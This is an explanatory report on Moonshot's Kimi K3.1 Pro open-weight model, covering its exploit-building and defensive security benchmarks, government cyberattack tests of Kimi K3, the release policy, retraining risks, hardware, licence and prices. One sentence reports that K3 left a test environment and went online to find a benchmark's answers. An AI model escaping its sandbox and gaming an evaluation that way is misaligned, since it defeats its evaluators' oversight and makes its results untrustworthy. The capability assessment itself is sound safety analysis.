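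The figure of a sixth may understate the removal's effect, because percentages near 100 have little room to differ. Odds, the ratio of successes to failures, have no upper limit. They were 0.5 for K3, 9.5 for the unfiltered version and about 4.3 for the released model. The removal therefore cut the odds by more than half, though they are still more than eight times K3's. On a logarithmic scale, it reversed 27% of the rise.

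Antipov (2026), in *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*, a report on the Russian site SecurityLab, warns against reading 81% as the share of all programs that K3.1 Pro could break into. Moonshot prepared the tasks, told the model roughly where to look and set no strict limit on time or the length of its output. An attacker usually has to find the flaw first, and may get only one chance before someone notices.

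### How much the comparison can show

The test probably has only 21 tasks. All four scores are multiples of 1/21, rounded to one decimal place, which would be very unlikely if the test had, say, 200 tasks. It could have 42 or 63 tasks, but then the number solved would have to be a multiple of two or three, respectively, for all four scores.

The measured effect of the removal is a difference of two tasks out of 21. If the removal had made no difference and the two versions gave different results on only two tasks, both results would favour the unfiltered version a quarter of the time by chance. Maier calls the effect "measurable but limited", but the comparison is too small to show that the removal worked. It is still plausible that it did, because a model usually gets better at the kinds of task it trains on.

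The rise from K3 is much more certain. If K3.1 Pro solved every task K3 solved and ten more, the probability that all ten changes would go the same way by chance is about one in a thousand.

A larger test, or more runs of the same test, would settle the question. Moonshot could run each version 20 times on every task and publish the success rates. It could also repeat the training from a different random starting point, since two training runs on the same data can produce slightly different models.

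If the small effect is real, it has at least two possible explanations. The filter may have missed much of the security material, because a lot of it looks like ordinary programming. For example, a discussion of why a program crashes on unusual input might never mention security. Or the filter may have worked well, and the model may have learned to build exploits mainly from general coding. A model that can trace a crash to its cause, write a small test program and keep going after 30 failures already has many of the skills needed to build an exploit.

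If the filter missed a lot, a better filter would bring the hacking score down further. If general coding ability is responsible, Moonshot could lower the score much further only by making the model worse at the coding it is sold for. Training several smaller models with increasingly strict filters would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the hacking score fell while the coding score held steady, that would suggest the original filter had missed a lot.

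According to Antipov, Moonshot says the model kept its strength in ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro's good coding results fit this, but readers would need the unfiltered version's scores on tests such as Terminal-Bench 4.0 to know whether the removal weakened its coding. Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison, which would be more useful if it included any loss of ordinary coding ability.

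### Tests of finding and fixing flaws

Outside testers have confirmed that K3.1 Pro is much better than K3 at security work, though on a different part of it. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a Cyber Index to measure how well models help an organisation's own security team. It combines three evaluations:

- **CWE-Bench-AA** has 120 private tasks. The model looks for a flaw in a given area of a real project and repairs it without breaking anything else.
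- **DeepsecBench-AA** compares the flaws a model reports in open-source applications with a private list that experts have verified.
- **CyberGym-E2E-AA** has 131 tasks, each from a different open-source project in C or C++. The model has to discover a memory error, reproduce it and repair it.

None of these tests requires a working exploit. Franzen reports that K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the index, up from 41% for K3, and 95% on CyberGym-E2E-AA, up from 58%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 57% on the index.

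The largest gain was on CyberGym-E2E-AA, which draws on a public dataset, so similar tasks could have been in the training data. But that test alone can't account for the rise in the index. If the three evaluations count equally, K3.1 Pro gained an average of about 16 points on the other two, which are private, and scored about 48% on them. That score would leave it far from finding every flaw that an expert would.

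Artificial Analysis ranks K3.1 Pro above DeepSeek's model, but Moonshot's exploit test ranks it below. The removal may have worked as intended and weakened exploit building more than repair, which would be close to ideal for a company that wants to help defenders. However, K3.1 Pro is probably only one task behind DeepSeek on Moonshot's test, so the reversal could easily be chance. Running the unfiltered version on the Cyber Index would be a better test. If it also scored about 64%, that would suggest the removal hadn't made the model less useful to defenders.

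Finding flaws is useful to attackers as well. Moonshot's test gives the model a hint about the flaw, while CyberGym-E2E-AA requires it to search for one, so the two tests cover different stages of the same work. K3.1 Pro does well on both, but the tests use different flaws, and neither shows how often the model could complete the whole sequence against software that hadn't been prepared for a test.

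### Government tests of Kimi K3

The most thorough published tests of exploit building were done on K3. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together in July, before Moonshot released the weights. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2% on ExploitBench, a public test from Carnegie Mellon University. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, and the leading American models, which AISI and CAISI didn't name, averaged 76.2%.

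ExploitBench has 41 tasks based on recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and it gives credit for each stage on the way to a complete exploit. K3 scored 32.2%, all of it for partial progress. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 never reached the last stage, full control over what the program runs, while the best American models reached it on 20 of the 41 tasks on average.

K3's score on Moonshot's test was almost the same, 33.3%, but that test counted a task as solved only if the model gained full control. Since K3 did this on a third of the tasks, Moonshot's test must be considerably easier for a model like K3, perhaps because of the hints, the three attempts or the choice of software. So K3.1 Pro's 81% can't be compared directly with the American models' 76.2%, and its ExploitBench score could be far lower.

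The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

| | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most capable US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most successful closed models did so in six and seven out of ten. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. The simulation is easier than a real network in some respects, because it has no defenders, doesn't penalise a model for setting off alarms and contains a route its designers deliberately included.

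K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The American models were tested with their safeguards off, so their scores measure capability rather than what an ordinary customer could get from them.

The assessment was preliminary. Because of how Moonshot hosted K3, the institutes ran only a selection of their tests, and they based their estimate of K3's overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. AISI planned to test K3 more fully once the weights were public.

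K3 attracted further scrutiny in August, when it left a test environment and went online to find a benchmark's answers, as Constantin reports.

*Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports tests of K3 that Irregular, a company that evaluates AI models for security risks, ran on its own machines. K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a task in Irregular's set of multi-stage attack scenarios. At the end of 2025, every publicly tested model had scored zero on that set, and closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026. On a harder set, which requires original research on real software, K3 made progress but did not complete any of the tasks.

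Irregular thinks K3 fell short of the best closed models mainly in reliability over long tasks, and to a lesser extent in knowledge of security. If that is right, removing security data has little effect on the main weakness. K3.1 Pro has improved most on long tasks, as its results on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and its command reliability on Agent Arena show. The general training that made it a better programming agent has probably also made it a better attacker.

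K3's low scores have another possible explanation, which would also make them a poor guide to K3.1 Pro. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that K3 may have learned mostly from the answers of Anthropic's Claude models, where safety filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so K3 would have seen few good examples of such help. Nobody has shown that K3 learned this way. In any case, K3.1 Pro went from 33.3% to 81% on Moonshot's test after the company had removed the security material it could identify, so it evidently didn't need many such examples.

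Neither government institute appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro, although anyone with the hardware has been able to run it since 4 November. ExploitBench would be the natural first test, since it is public and already has K3's score. A result well below the leading American models would support Moonshot's case for the release, while one near 76% would mean that three months of further training had closed most of a gap that looked large in July.

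### The rule for releasing weights

AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) quotes Moonshot as saying it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". Moonshot uses "absolute frontier" to mean the best ability of any model, open or closed. The announcement came about a week after China proposed export controls on some AI hacking tools. Moonshot says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. These presumably include Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, both out by July.

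A lag of three months or more would fit the recent trend. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that AISI found GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro about as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap was six to ten months.

The reasoning behind the rule is sensible, since attackers who can already use a better model gain little from the release of a slightly weaker one. The rule is also fairly specific, unlike a promise to release models "responsibly", which could justify almost any release.

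However, the rule compares what the models can do and ignores who can use them. A closed model's maker can refuse requests, watch for suspicious patterns and ban customers. Someone who runs K3.1 Pro on their own machines faces none of these controls. Suppose a closed model can solve 90% of a set of hacking tasks, but its safeguards block most of them, so a criminal succeeds at only 20%. An open-weight model that solves 80% would be behind the frontier by Moonshot's definition, but it would quadruple the number of tasks the criminal could complete.

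The size of this effect depends on how well the closed models' safeguards work, and determined users sometimes get round them. It also depends on which other open-weight models are available. By Moonshot's count, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was already slightly better at exploits, so an attacker who could download that model gained little from K3.1 Pro on this measure. The removal may have put K3.1 Pro behind DeepSeek's model, since the unfiltered version would have been one task ahead and the released version is one task behind.

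That is a reasonable defence of this release, but every developer can use it in turn. If each one points to the last open model and adds only a little, the hacking ability of open models can still rise quickly. Moonshot's rule has the same weakness, because its limit rises whenever a closed model improves. It sets how far behind the frontier an open model should be, but doesn't set a level of ability that would be too dangerous to release.

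Outsiders also can't check whether Moonshot is keeping to the rule, because the comparison with closed models depends on the exploit test, which is unpublished. Publishing all the tasks would spoil the test by letting companies train on them, but Moonshot could share the tasks privately with AISI, CAISI or a firm such as Irregular. It could also name the closed models it compared and give their scores, which would take almost no effort.

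### The benefit to defenders

Moonshot argues that open weights help more organisations inspect and repair their own software, including old systems that rarely get a security review. It also thinks this kind of ability should spread gradually, as Maier explains.

A hospital might have a 20-year-old billing program whose maker has gone out of business. The hospital may not be allowed to send the code to an outside company, and nobody is going to pay experts to review it. A model on the hospital's own machines could look for flaws without the code leaving the building. If the hospital can't afford the hardware, a national health service might run one copy for all its hospitals.

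Closed models can also be awkward for defenders, because a request to check whether a flaw is dangerous looks much like a request from an attacker. Artificial Analysis reports how many Cyber Index tasks each model's safety filters blocked, even though all the tasks are defensive. A security team running an open-weight model isn't subject to an outside company's filter.

K3.1 Pro's result on the Cyber Index supports the first part of this argument, since the model can find and repair many flaws. It is much harder to judge whether defenders gain more than attackers. A defender who finds a flaw still has to write a repair, test it and install it on every affected machine, which can take months, while an attacker needs only one unrepaired machine. Moonshot's exploit test uses recently disclosed flaws, which are most dangerous before those repairs are installed.

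Defenders could gain the advantage over several years, because each repair is permanent and a well-maintained program may eventually have few serious flaws left for a model to find. This is least likely for the old and neglected systems in Moonshot's example. Their owners often have nobody to run the model or install the repairs, while attackers can search for such systems from anywhere in the world.

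The defenders' case also gives little reason to release the ability to build complete exploits. Security teams sometimes need a working exploit to prove that a flaw is serious, but most of the benefit Moonshot describes comes from finding and fixing flaws. A model with K3.1 Pro's score on the Cyber Index and K3's score on the exploit test would serve the hospital almost as well, but nobody knows how to train one.

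### A release that cannot be undone

If a closed model proves more dangerous than expected, its maker can quickly add a filter or withdraw it. Moonshot can do the same on its own service, but AsiaOne notes that a developer has much less power to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once a model's files have spread widely.

Testing before a release is therefore much more useful than testing after it. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of K3 four days before Moonshot released that model's weights, when a bad result could still have changed Moonshot's plan. By the time Moonshot released K3.1 Pro's weights, Artificial Analysis had scores for the model's defensive work, but the only evidence on exploits came from Moonshot.

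When the possible harm is uncertain and a release can't be reversed, there is good reason to wait for better evidence, although a release isn't wrong just because it's permanent, since defenders also keep its benefits. Moonshot would have lost some publicity by waiting a month, but outside testers would have had time to run ExploitBench.

### Whether further training could restore the ability

Anyone with enough computing power can train open weights further, and could restore some of the hacking ability that Moonshot removed. Antipov points out that nobody yet knows how hard this would be for K3.1 Pro. Research on filtering gives some reason to hope that removed abilities are hard to restore in general, but less reason to hope so for this model.

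For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and removed text related to biological threats from the training data of some of them. They then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of such text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. The filtering did not reduce their performance on unrelated subjects.

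Later work suggests that the method could also suit large models. *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) found that filtering medical material out of the training data worked better as models grew. The largest filtered models did about as well on medical text as unfiltered models trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power.

Both studies filtered the data from the start of training, so the models never learned the material. Moonshot filtered only the later stages, and the text in K3's first stage must have included a good deal about security. Further training would partly revive knowledge the model already has, which is usually much easier than teaching it from nothing.

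The subject also matters, because biology and medicine contain many facts that a model can't work out for itself, such as how a particular virus behaves, while building exploits depends more on programming skill, which Moonshot deliberately kept. The models in *Deep Ignorance* could still use the missing information when someone included it in the prompt, and K3.1 Pro can use a web browser to look up many of the facts it lacks.

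Cost is probably the main obstacle to restoring the ability. Training a model this large takes a big cluster of expensive chips, and RL also needs suitable tasks and scoring rules. That would stop most criminals, but not a government or a large company. AISI or CAISI could measure the cost by training K3.1 Pro on a fixed set of security tasks and recording how quickly its ExploitBench score rose.

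Many attackers would have no reason to undo the removal, because it took away at most a small part of the ability and extra attempts could make up for it. If all the tasks were equally hard, the released model would succeed on about 42% of single attempts, and would need between four and five attempts to match what the unfiltered version achieved in three. Real tasks vary in difficulty, and the model may never succeed at some of them, but for the rest an attacker would only have to let it run a little longer.

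## The published weights, their licence and the hardware they need

Anyone can download K3.1 Pro for free, but running it takes about 1.6 terabytes (TB) of fast memory. Among eight-chip AI servers, only the newest have that much. Moonshot's licence probably has little effect on most users and mainly restricts companies that sell access to models.

### What Moonshot published

Moonshot AI publishes the weights on its Hugging Face page, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, as Safetensors files. This format holds only numbers and labels, so opening a file can't start a hidden program. The release also includes Python code that defines how K3.1 Pro works in Transformers, a common software library for running models. The loading command on the page turns on trust_remote_code, which lets Moonshot's code run on the user's machine, so a bank or a ministry would want someone to read that code first.

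The page also gives commands for running the model with vLLM. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for the model on its Atlas A3 and Ascend 950 systems, through SGLang and a version of vLLM for Ascend chips. Huawei's support matters most to Chinese companies, which can't buy Nvidia's best chips.

K3.1 Pro's files should be almost exactly the same size as K3's. Hyperstack, a company that rents out AI chips, downloaded K3's 96 weight files and measured them at 1,560.94 gigabytes (GB). The new model has the same number of parameters, and on launch day Moonshot was serving it in K3's number format, MXFP4, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed* (2026), a page on the price-comparison site ModelIndex. Hugging Face labels both models "8-bit precision", probably because their files pack two 4-bit numbers into each 8-bit byte. Actual 8-bit weights would make the files nearly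 twice as large.

Moonshot did not publish the training data or training code, so outsiders can't repeat the training or check how thoroughly the company removed security material from its later stages. They can still run the model, study its parameters and train it further.

### From parameters to terabytes

Companies usually train models with 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each. At that size, 2.8 trillion parameters need 5.6 TB, compared with 1.4 TB at half a byte each. 问舟 gives both figures and concludes that a single machine with consumer graphics cards has practically no chance of running the model. Just holding K3's files would take 49 cards with 32 GB each.

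Spheron, another chip-rental company, points out that those files are about 160 GB larger than the half-byte estimate. The difference comes from the details of MXFP4.

MXFP4 stores each parameter in 4 bits, which can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6 and their negatives. Most parameters are much smaller than 0.5, so each group of 32 shares an 8-bit scale, a power of two that multiplies the stored values. If the scale is 1/64, a parameter of 0.045 is divided by 1/64 to give 2.88, which is rounded to 3 and read back as 3/64, or about 0.047. Sharing the 8 bits among 32 parameters adds a quarter of a bit to each, for a total of 4.25 bits, or about 0.53 bytes, per parameter.

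Only the routed experts use this format. NVIDIA's guide to running K3 lists the rest of the model as 16-bit. With the parameter counts for K3, the sum comes out like this:

| Part of the model | Parameters (billions) | Bytes per parameter | Size (GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,723 | 0.53 | 1,447 |
| Everything else | 57 | 2 | 114 |
| Total | 2,780 | | 1,561 |

The result is within a gigabyte of Hyperstack's measurement. The download would take about three and a half hours at one gigabit per second, the speed of a fast office connection.

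Rounding parameters this coarsely normally makes a model somewhat less accurate. Moonshot reduced this effect by training K3 with the rounding applied, so that training could find parameters that still work well after rounding. Lambda, a cloud company, lists this method as "quantization-aware training". A 16-bit copy of K3 would therefore take up more than three times as much space and probably be only slightly better, if at all.

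### The servers that can hold it

AI companies usually buy chips in servers that hold eight each. The table shows how much memory four kinds of Nvidia server have, and how many servers K3 needs in the set-ups that hosting companies and software developers describe. K3.1 Pro should need the same number.

| Chip | Memory in an eight-chip server (GB) | Servers for one copy of K3 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 640 | 4 |
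| H200 | 1,128 | 2 |
| B200 | 1,536 | 2 |
| B300 | 2,304 | 1 |

A B200 server is 25 GB short, less than 2% of the files' size, so the model won't load. A B300 server has about 743 GB left over, but it needs much of that for the KV cache, which grows with the number of users and the length of their texts, and for the KDA tables. Each text in progress needs its own set of KDA tables, whose size doesn't depend on the text's length. vLLM's settings for K3 list the H200, B300, GB300 and AMD's MI355X as tested.

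Moonshot's previous line of models needed much less hardware. Kimi K2.6 takes up about 594 GB in a 4-bit format and fits on one H200 server, according to *Serving Kimi K2.6 on DGX H200 with vLLM and SLURM*, a guide from the Bulgarian supercomputing centre Discoverer. An organisation that bought one of these servers for K2.6 in the spring would have to buy another to run K3.1 Pro.

Lambda describes running one copy of K3 across two servers, for text only. Each server holds about half of the layers, and each of its eight chips holds a slice of every layer in that half. The eight chips exchange partial results within every layer, so they need very fast links. The two servers exchange much less, because the first only passes its finished result to the second.

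Hyperstack rents out 32 H100 chips, enough for K3, at $64 an hour, or about $47,000 a month. Moonshot charges $10 per million tokens of K3.1 Pro's output, so $64 would buy 6.4 million tokens. Ignoring charges for input, the rented chips would have to produce almost 1,800 tokens a second, day and night, to match Moonshot's price. The break-even point is lower for agents, because they read a great deal of input and Moonshot charges for that too, and newer chips may be cheaper per token. Even so, a single hospital would rarely have that much work for the model, so it would run K3.1 Pro itself for privacy rather than to save money.

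### Why the inactive parameters still take up memory

The model uses only 104 billion parameters for each token. This reduces the arithmetic but not the storage, because the router makes a new selection of parameters for every token in every layer.

If the router chose experts evenly and at random, each token would use 16 of the 896 experts in a layer. The model would use more than 80% of them within 100 tokens and about 99% within 250 tokens, which is less than a page of text. A server that answers many people at once therefore needs nearly all the experts all the time.

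Someone could keep the experts on a disk and load only those the router picks. The routed experts for one token total about 26 GB, so a drive that reads 10 GB a second would need 2.6 seconds per token. An answer of 1,000 tokens would take 43 minutes, not counting the reasoning before it, which can be far longer. Keeping the most used experts in memory would help, but routing is balanced, so no small group of experts accounts for most of the use.

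Unsloth's *MiniMax-M3.1-Flash* guide likewise advises users of that smaller Chinese mixture-of-experts model to plan for enough memory to hold all 428 billion parameters, although only 23 billion are active for each token.

### Smaller and modified versions

Unsloth specialises in compressing models to fit on smaller machines. Its results for MiniMax's model, which like K3.1 Pro came with 4-bit experts, suggest what compression could do for K3.1 Pro. Unsloth reduced MiniMax's model from 259 GB to 129 GB, and reports that the smallest version got the next token right about 90% of the time, apparently meaning that it matched the full model's choice. The same proportional reduction would bring K3.1 Pro down to about 780 GB, which would fit on one H200 server but not on an ordinary desktop computer. A different token isn't always a worse one, but an agent writes many thousands of tokens in a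 long job, so there are many points at which a small change could cause an error.

Huxiu (虎嗅) reported on launch day that Moonshot is working on a "Flash" version. Chinese companies usually give that name to models that trade some ability for speed and lower cost. A much smaller model would help people with modest hardware more than any compressed copy of K3.1 Pro. Huxiu also reported that the next flagship will have even more parameters.

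Others can also modify the weights and publish the result. Local Model Watch (2026), a Japanese site that follows open-weight models, listed an unofficial modified version on 30 November but marked the information as unconfirmed.

### The licence

K3.1 Pro's licence probably repeats the terms of the one Moonshot wrote for K3 in July, with the name changed. A company that plans to sell something built on K3.1 Pro should still check the licence file that comes with the weights.

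Moonshot AI's licence for K3 begins with a broad permission. Anyone may use, copy, change, further train, distribute and sell the model, free of charge. Five numbered clauses follow:

1. Copies of the model have to include the copyright notice and the permission, and users have to obey the law.
2. A company that runs a "Model as a Service" business needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use, if the company and its affiliates together take in more than $20 million in any 12 consecutive months.
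3. A commercial product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, has to display the name "Kimi K3" prominently.
4. Clauses 2 and 3 don't cover internal use, or use through Moonshot's own products and certified partners.
5. Moonshot offers no warranty and accepts no liability for the model or its output.

"Model as a Service" means letting outsiders run or further train a language model with real control over the inputs, settings or training data, usually through an API. A product that uses the model only inside particular features doesn't count, and neither does a service that merely forwards requests to another host.

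A company that needs Moonshot's agreement needs it for every commercial use of K3, not just for hosting the model, and all of the company's revenue counts, whatever the source. Suppose a cloud company earns $50 million a year, mostly from renting out storage, and also sells API access to a different open-weight model. It would need an agreement even to use K3 in its customer-service chatbot. A car maker with a thousand times the revenue could give K3 to all its engineers without an agreement. A coding assistant that earns $30 million a month wouldn't need one either, but it would have to display the model's name.

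Interconnected, a technology newsletter, calls the $20 million threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds it. Moonshot probably set it low on purpose. A rival host doesn't have to recover the cost of training K3, so it could offer the same model for less than Moonshot does. The agreement required above the threshold lets Moonshot ask for a share of the revenue, while small hosts can start without one.

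Kimi K2's July 2025 licence had no such requirement. It was the MIT licence, a short, very permissive licence common in software, with one added condition. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, quotes that condition, which required large products to display "Kimi K2" and used the same two thresholds as clause 3. Moonshot therefore kept the naming rule for K3 and added the restriction on selling access.

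That restriction is one reason to call the Kimi models open-weight and not open source. The Open Source Initiative, whose definition of open source is the most widely used, doesn't accept licences that treat particular kinds of business differently. Its definition for AI also requires the training code and a detailed description of the training data. Moonshot hasn't released the training code, so K3.1 Pro wouldn't meet that definition even under the plain MIT licence. With ordinary software, a programmer can use the source code to see how a program works and build it again. People can run and change K3.1 Pro with its 2.8 trillion weights, but they can learn much less from them about how it was made.

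### Other hosts

People without the hardware can pay a hosting service to run the model. On 23 October, ModelIndex listed two services for K3.1 Pro, both Moonshot's own, because no one else had the weights yet. More will probably appear once other companies can download the weights, as happened with K3. *Kimi K3 API Pricing & Speed* (2026) listed 26 providers on 5 October, ten weeks after K3's weights came out. The number of companies may be lower, because ModelIndex can count two services from one company separately.

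Three of K3's hosts charged similar prices but gave very different service.

| Host | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Wait for the first token | Tokens per second | Uptime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relace | $0.65 / $13 | 1.1 seconds | 150 | 90.1% |
| InferenceNet | $0.67 / $14 | 57.9 seconds | 7 | 99.8% |
| Wafer | $0.70 / $15 | 0.9 seconds | 69 | 99.5% |

At these speeds, a 3,000-token answer would take about 21 seconds from Relace and eight minutes from InferenceNet. But Relace was unavailable about a tenth of the time, which could be worse than slow answers for a company that runs agents overnight. These figures come from one point in time and can change with demand or new servers.

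When Moonshot AI charged $3 for input and $15 for output, all three hosts charged less than a quarter of its input price but offered little or no discount on output. Agents read far more than they write, so the cheaper input could still save their users a lot. K3.1 Pro's lower launch price leaves other hosts less room to undercut Moonshot in this way.

Price and speed also don't show whether a host runs the model correctly. A host can round the parameters more coarsely to save memory. It can also set up the software so that the model loses its earlier reasoning, which Moonshot warned could make K3 unstable. A customer can check for these problems by sending the same 50 coding tasks to the host and to Moonshot and comparing how many each solves.

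## Prices, speed and products

Moonshot charges $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million tokens of output for K3.1 Pro, a third less than for K3. But K3.1 Pro uses more tokens, so an average task on the Intelligence Index costs slightly more than it did with K3.

### List prices

The table gives API prices in US dollars per million tokens, as they stood in late October.

| Model | Input | Output |
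|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro Highspeed | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 2.00 | 10.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.00 | 20.00 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, off-peak | 0.15 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, peak hours | 0.30 | 1.20 |

K3.1 Pro costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and half as much as Opus 5.5, as Willison noted on launch day. 李 writes in *单Token降价撞上Agent高消耗，Kimi K3.1 Pro上线48小时即致歉，补偿25%用量* that the model costs a fifth as much as comparable flagship models, which isn't true of Opus 5.5.

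DeepSeek is far cheaper. 虎嗅 calculates that a million tokens each of input and output cost $12 from Moonshot and $0.75 from DeepSeek, or $1.50 at peak hours. K3.1 Pro can still be worth the higher price if it completes work that a cheaper model gets wrong. If it costs a dollar more per job and each failed job takes $10 of someone's time to fix, it saves money overall when it prevents more than one failure in every ten jobs. K3.1 Pro led DeepSeek's model by more than 20 percentage points on Terminal-Bench 4.0, but the two were close on Agent Arena.

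虎嗅 suggests that Moonshot is trying to win customers from American flagship models, since Moonshot earns more abroad than in China. The company told investors that its annual recurring revenue had passed $1 billion by August, according to a Bloomberg report that 虎嗅 cites. That was more than triple the June figure.

### Caching and the cost of an agent's work

Moonshot caches its processing of the text an agent resends at every step and charges $0.20 per million tokens to reuse it, a tenth of the normal input price. The cached price is the same for Highspeed.

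Suppose an agent takes 40 steps to fix a program and sends an average of 50,000 tokens per step, for a total of 2 million input tokens. Suppose also that 90% of this input is in Moonshot's cache and that the model writes 60,000 tokens.

| | Tokens | K3.1 Pro | Highspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cached input | 1,800,000 | $0.36 | $0.36 |
| Other input | 200,000 | $0.40 | $0.80 |
| Output | 60,000 | $0.60 | $1.20 |
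| Total | | $1.36 | $2.36 |

The same run would cost $2.04 on K3, and $4.60 on K3.1 Pro without any caching.

Moonshot also lists a charge for writing to the cache, but with the default settings it doesn't raise the total cost. Moonshot bills each input token only once, as cached, newly written or uncached, and storing text for five minutes costs $2 per million tokens, the same as ordinary input. Storing it for an hour costs $4 per million. If the agent in the example stored all its new input for an hour, the run would cost $1.76 instead of $1.36.

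One-hour storage suits people who often pause for more than five minutes between requests. A lawyer might ask three questions, 20 minutes apart, about a million-token case file. With five-minute storage, the file would cost $2 each time, or $6 in total. With one-hour storage, it would cost $4 for the first question and $0.20 for each of the others, or $4.40 in total. Each reuse restarts the storage period at no extra charge, so an agent that sends a request every minute needs only the five-minute option.

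The discount applies only to text that matches from the beginning of the request, so a program that puts the current time at the top of every request gets no discount.

Moonshot AI charges 60% of the standard price for requests sent in a batch by customers who can wait for their results. This would suit a company that wants to summarise 1,000 contracts overnight. Batching is less useful for agents, which need each answer before they can take the next step.

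### Cost per task

Models use different numbers of tokens for the same task, so Artificial Analysis also calculates an average cost per task on its Intelligence Index. For each evaluation, it divides the total charge for input, caching, reasoning and answers by the number of tasks. It then averages the results with the index's weights.

K3.1 Pro cost $2.11 per task. K3 had cost $2.00 in September, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 (max) vs. Claude Sonnet 5 (Adaptive Reasoning, High Effort)*. At K3.1 Pro's lower prices, K3's token use would have cost about $1.33 per task, which implies that K3.1 Pro used about 58% more tokens, weighted by price. Small changes to the index between the two measurements may explain part of the increase. Some of the extra tokens may also have been worth the money, because an agent that gives up early costs less but fails the task.

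K3.1 Pro produced 150 million output tokens over the index, compared with a median of 87 million for similar models. At $10 per million, its output costs $1,500, while the median amount would cost $870. Reasoning is billed as output, so a short answer can be expensive. If the model reasons for 3,000 tokens before writing a 200-token reply, the customer pays 3.2 cents for output instead of the 0.2 cents the reply alone would cost.

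송 reported that Opus 5.5 cost $5.98 per task at maximum effort, which is 2.8 times as much as K3.1 Pro. Its list price is only twice as high, so if both models received a similar discount for cached input, Opus must have used about 40% more tokens, weighted by price. K3.1 Pro is wordier than the typical model, but apparently not wordier than Opus at maximum effort. Opus scored three points higher on the version of the index used for these costs.

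The comparison with OpenAI is less clear. In July, Artificial Analysis put K3 at $0.94 per task and GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04. The two costs were close, but that may not hold for GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose token use could be quite different. K3's cost per task more than doubled between July and September, although its price stayed the same, because the tests in the index had changed.

Customers can save money by lowering the reasoning effort. K3 cost $1.15 per task at low effort, a saving of more than 40%, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*. Moonshot AI sets K3.1 Pro to maximum effort by default, so a developer who never changes the setting pays the most. Other companies' models have similar settings. Claude Opus 5, which is older than Opus 5.5, cost $1.10 at low effort in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3*. Testing both at several levels and comparing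 the cost of each successful job would help someone choose between Kimi and Claude.

### Speed

Artificial Analysis measured K3.1 Pro at about 77 tokens per second, slightly below the average of 81 for comparable models. Readings in the first week ranged from 73 to 81. K3 ran at 38 in September, so K3.1 Pro is about twice as fast. The switch to sparse attention may have helped, but the speed of a hosted model also depends on how many chips the company uses and how many customers share them.

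K3.1 Pro's long answers add more time than its slightly low speed does. At the measured speeds, it would take about 80% longer to write its 150 million tokens than an average-speed model would take to write 87 million.

Moonshot AI generally cuts off a request after two hours. At 77 tokens per second, K3.1 Pro could write about 550,000 tokens in that time, which is less than the maximum output of 943,718 tokens listed in *Kimi K3.1 Pro API Pricing & Speed*. A developer who wanted an answer of the maximum length would have to split the job or use Highspeed.

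### Highspeed

Moonshot AI advertises Highspeed as two to three times as fast as the standard version. According to Franzen, it also claims that the two are equally intelligent. Nobody outside the company appears to have published a test of either claim.

Both claims are plausible. A company can speed up a model by letting fewer customers share each chip, which costs more but leaves the answers unchanged. It can also have a small model predict the next few tokens and the large one check them all at once, which is faster than generating them one by one and doesn't have to lower quality either. Rounding the parameters more coarsely might lower quality, but ModelIndex lists both versions in the same MXFP4 format.

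A tester could check this by giving both versions the same 200 coding tasks, at the same effort and times of day, and recording the pass rate, writing speed and number of tokens per task. The token count matters because a version that wrote twice as fast would save no time if it also wrote twice as much.

Even if Moonshot's figures are right, a faster model doesn't speed up everything an agent does, as Franzen points out. In the example above, the standard model would need about 13 minutes to write 60,000 tokens, and Highspeed would need 4.5 to 6.5 minutes. If the agent also spent ten minutes waiting for tests and other programs, the whole job would take 14 to 17 minutes instead of 23, making it about 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast.

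Highspeed would add $1 to the cost of that run and save roughly seven to nine minutes. The extra dollar is worth paying if a programmer is waiting for the result, but not if the job runs overnight.

### Kimi's apps and subscriptions

On launch day, Moonshot made both versions available in the Kimi chatbot, Kimi Work, the coding product Kimi Code and the API. It also launched 3D Make, which lets users view and edit the model's 3D objects and export them for printing, according to 虎嗅. In company workspaces, K3.1 Pro is off until an administrator turns it on.

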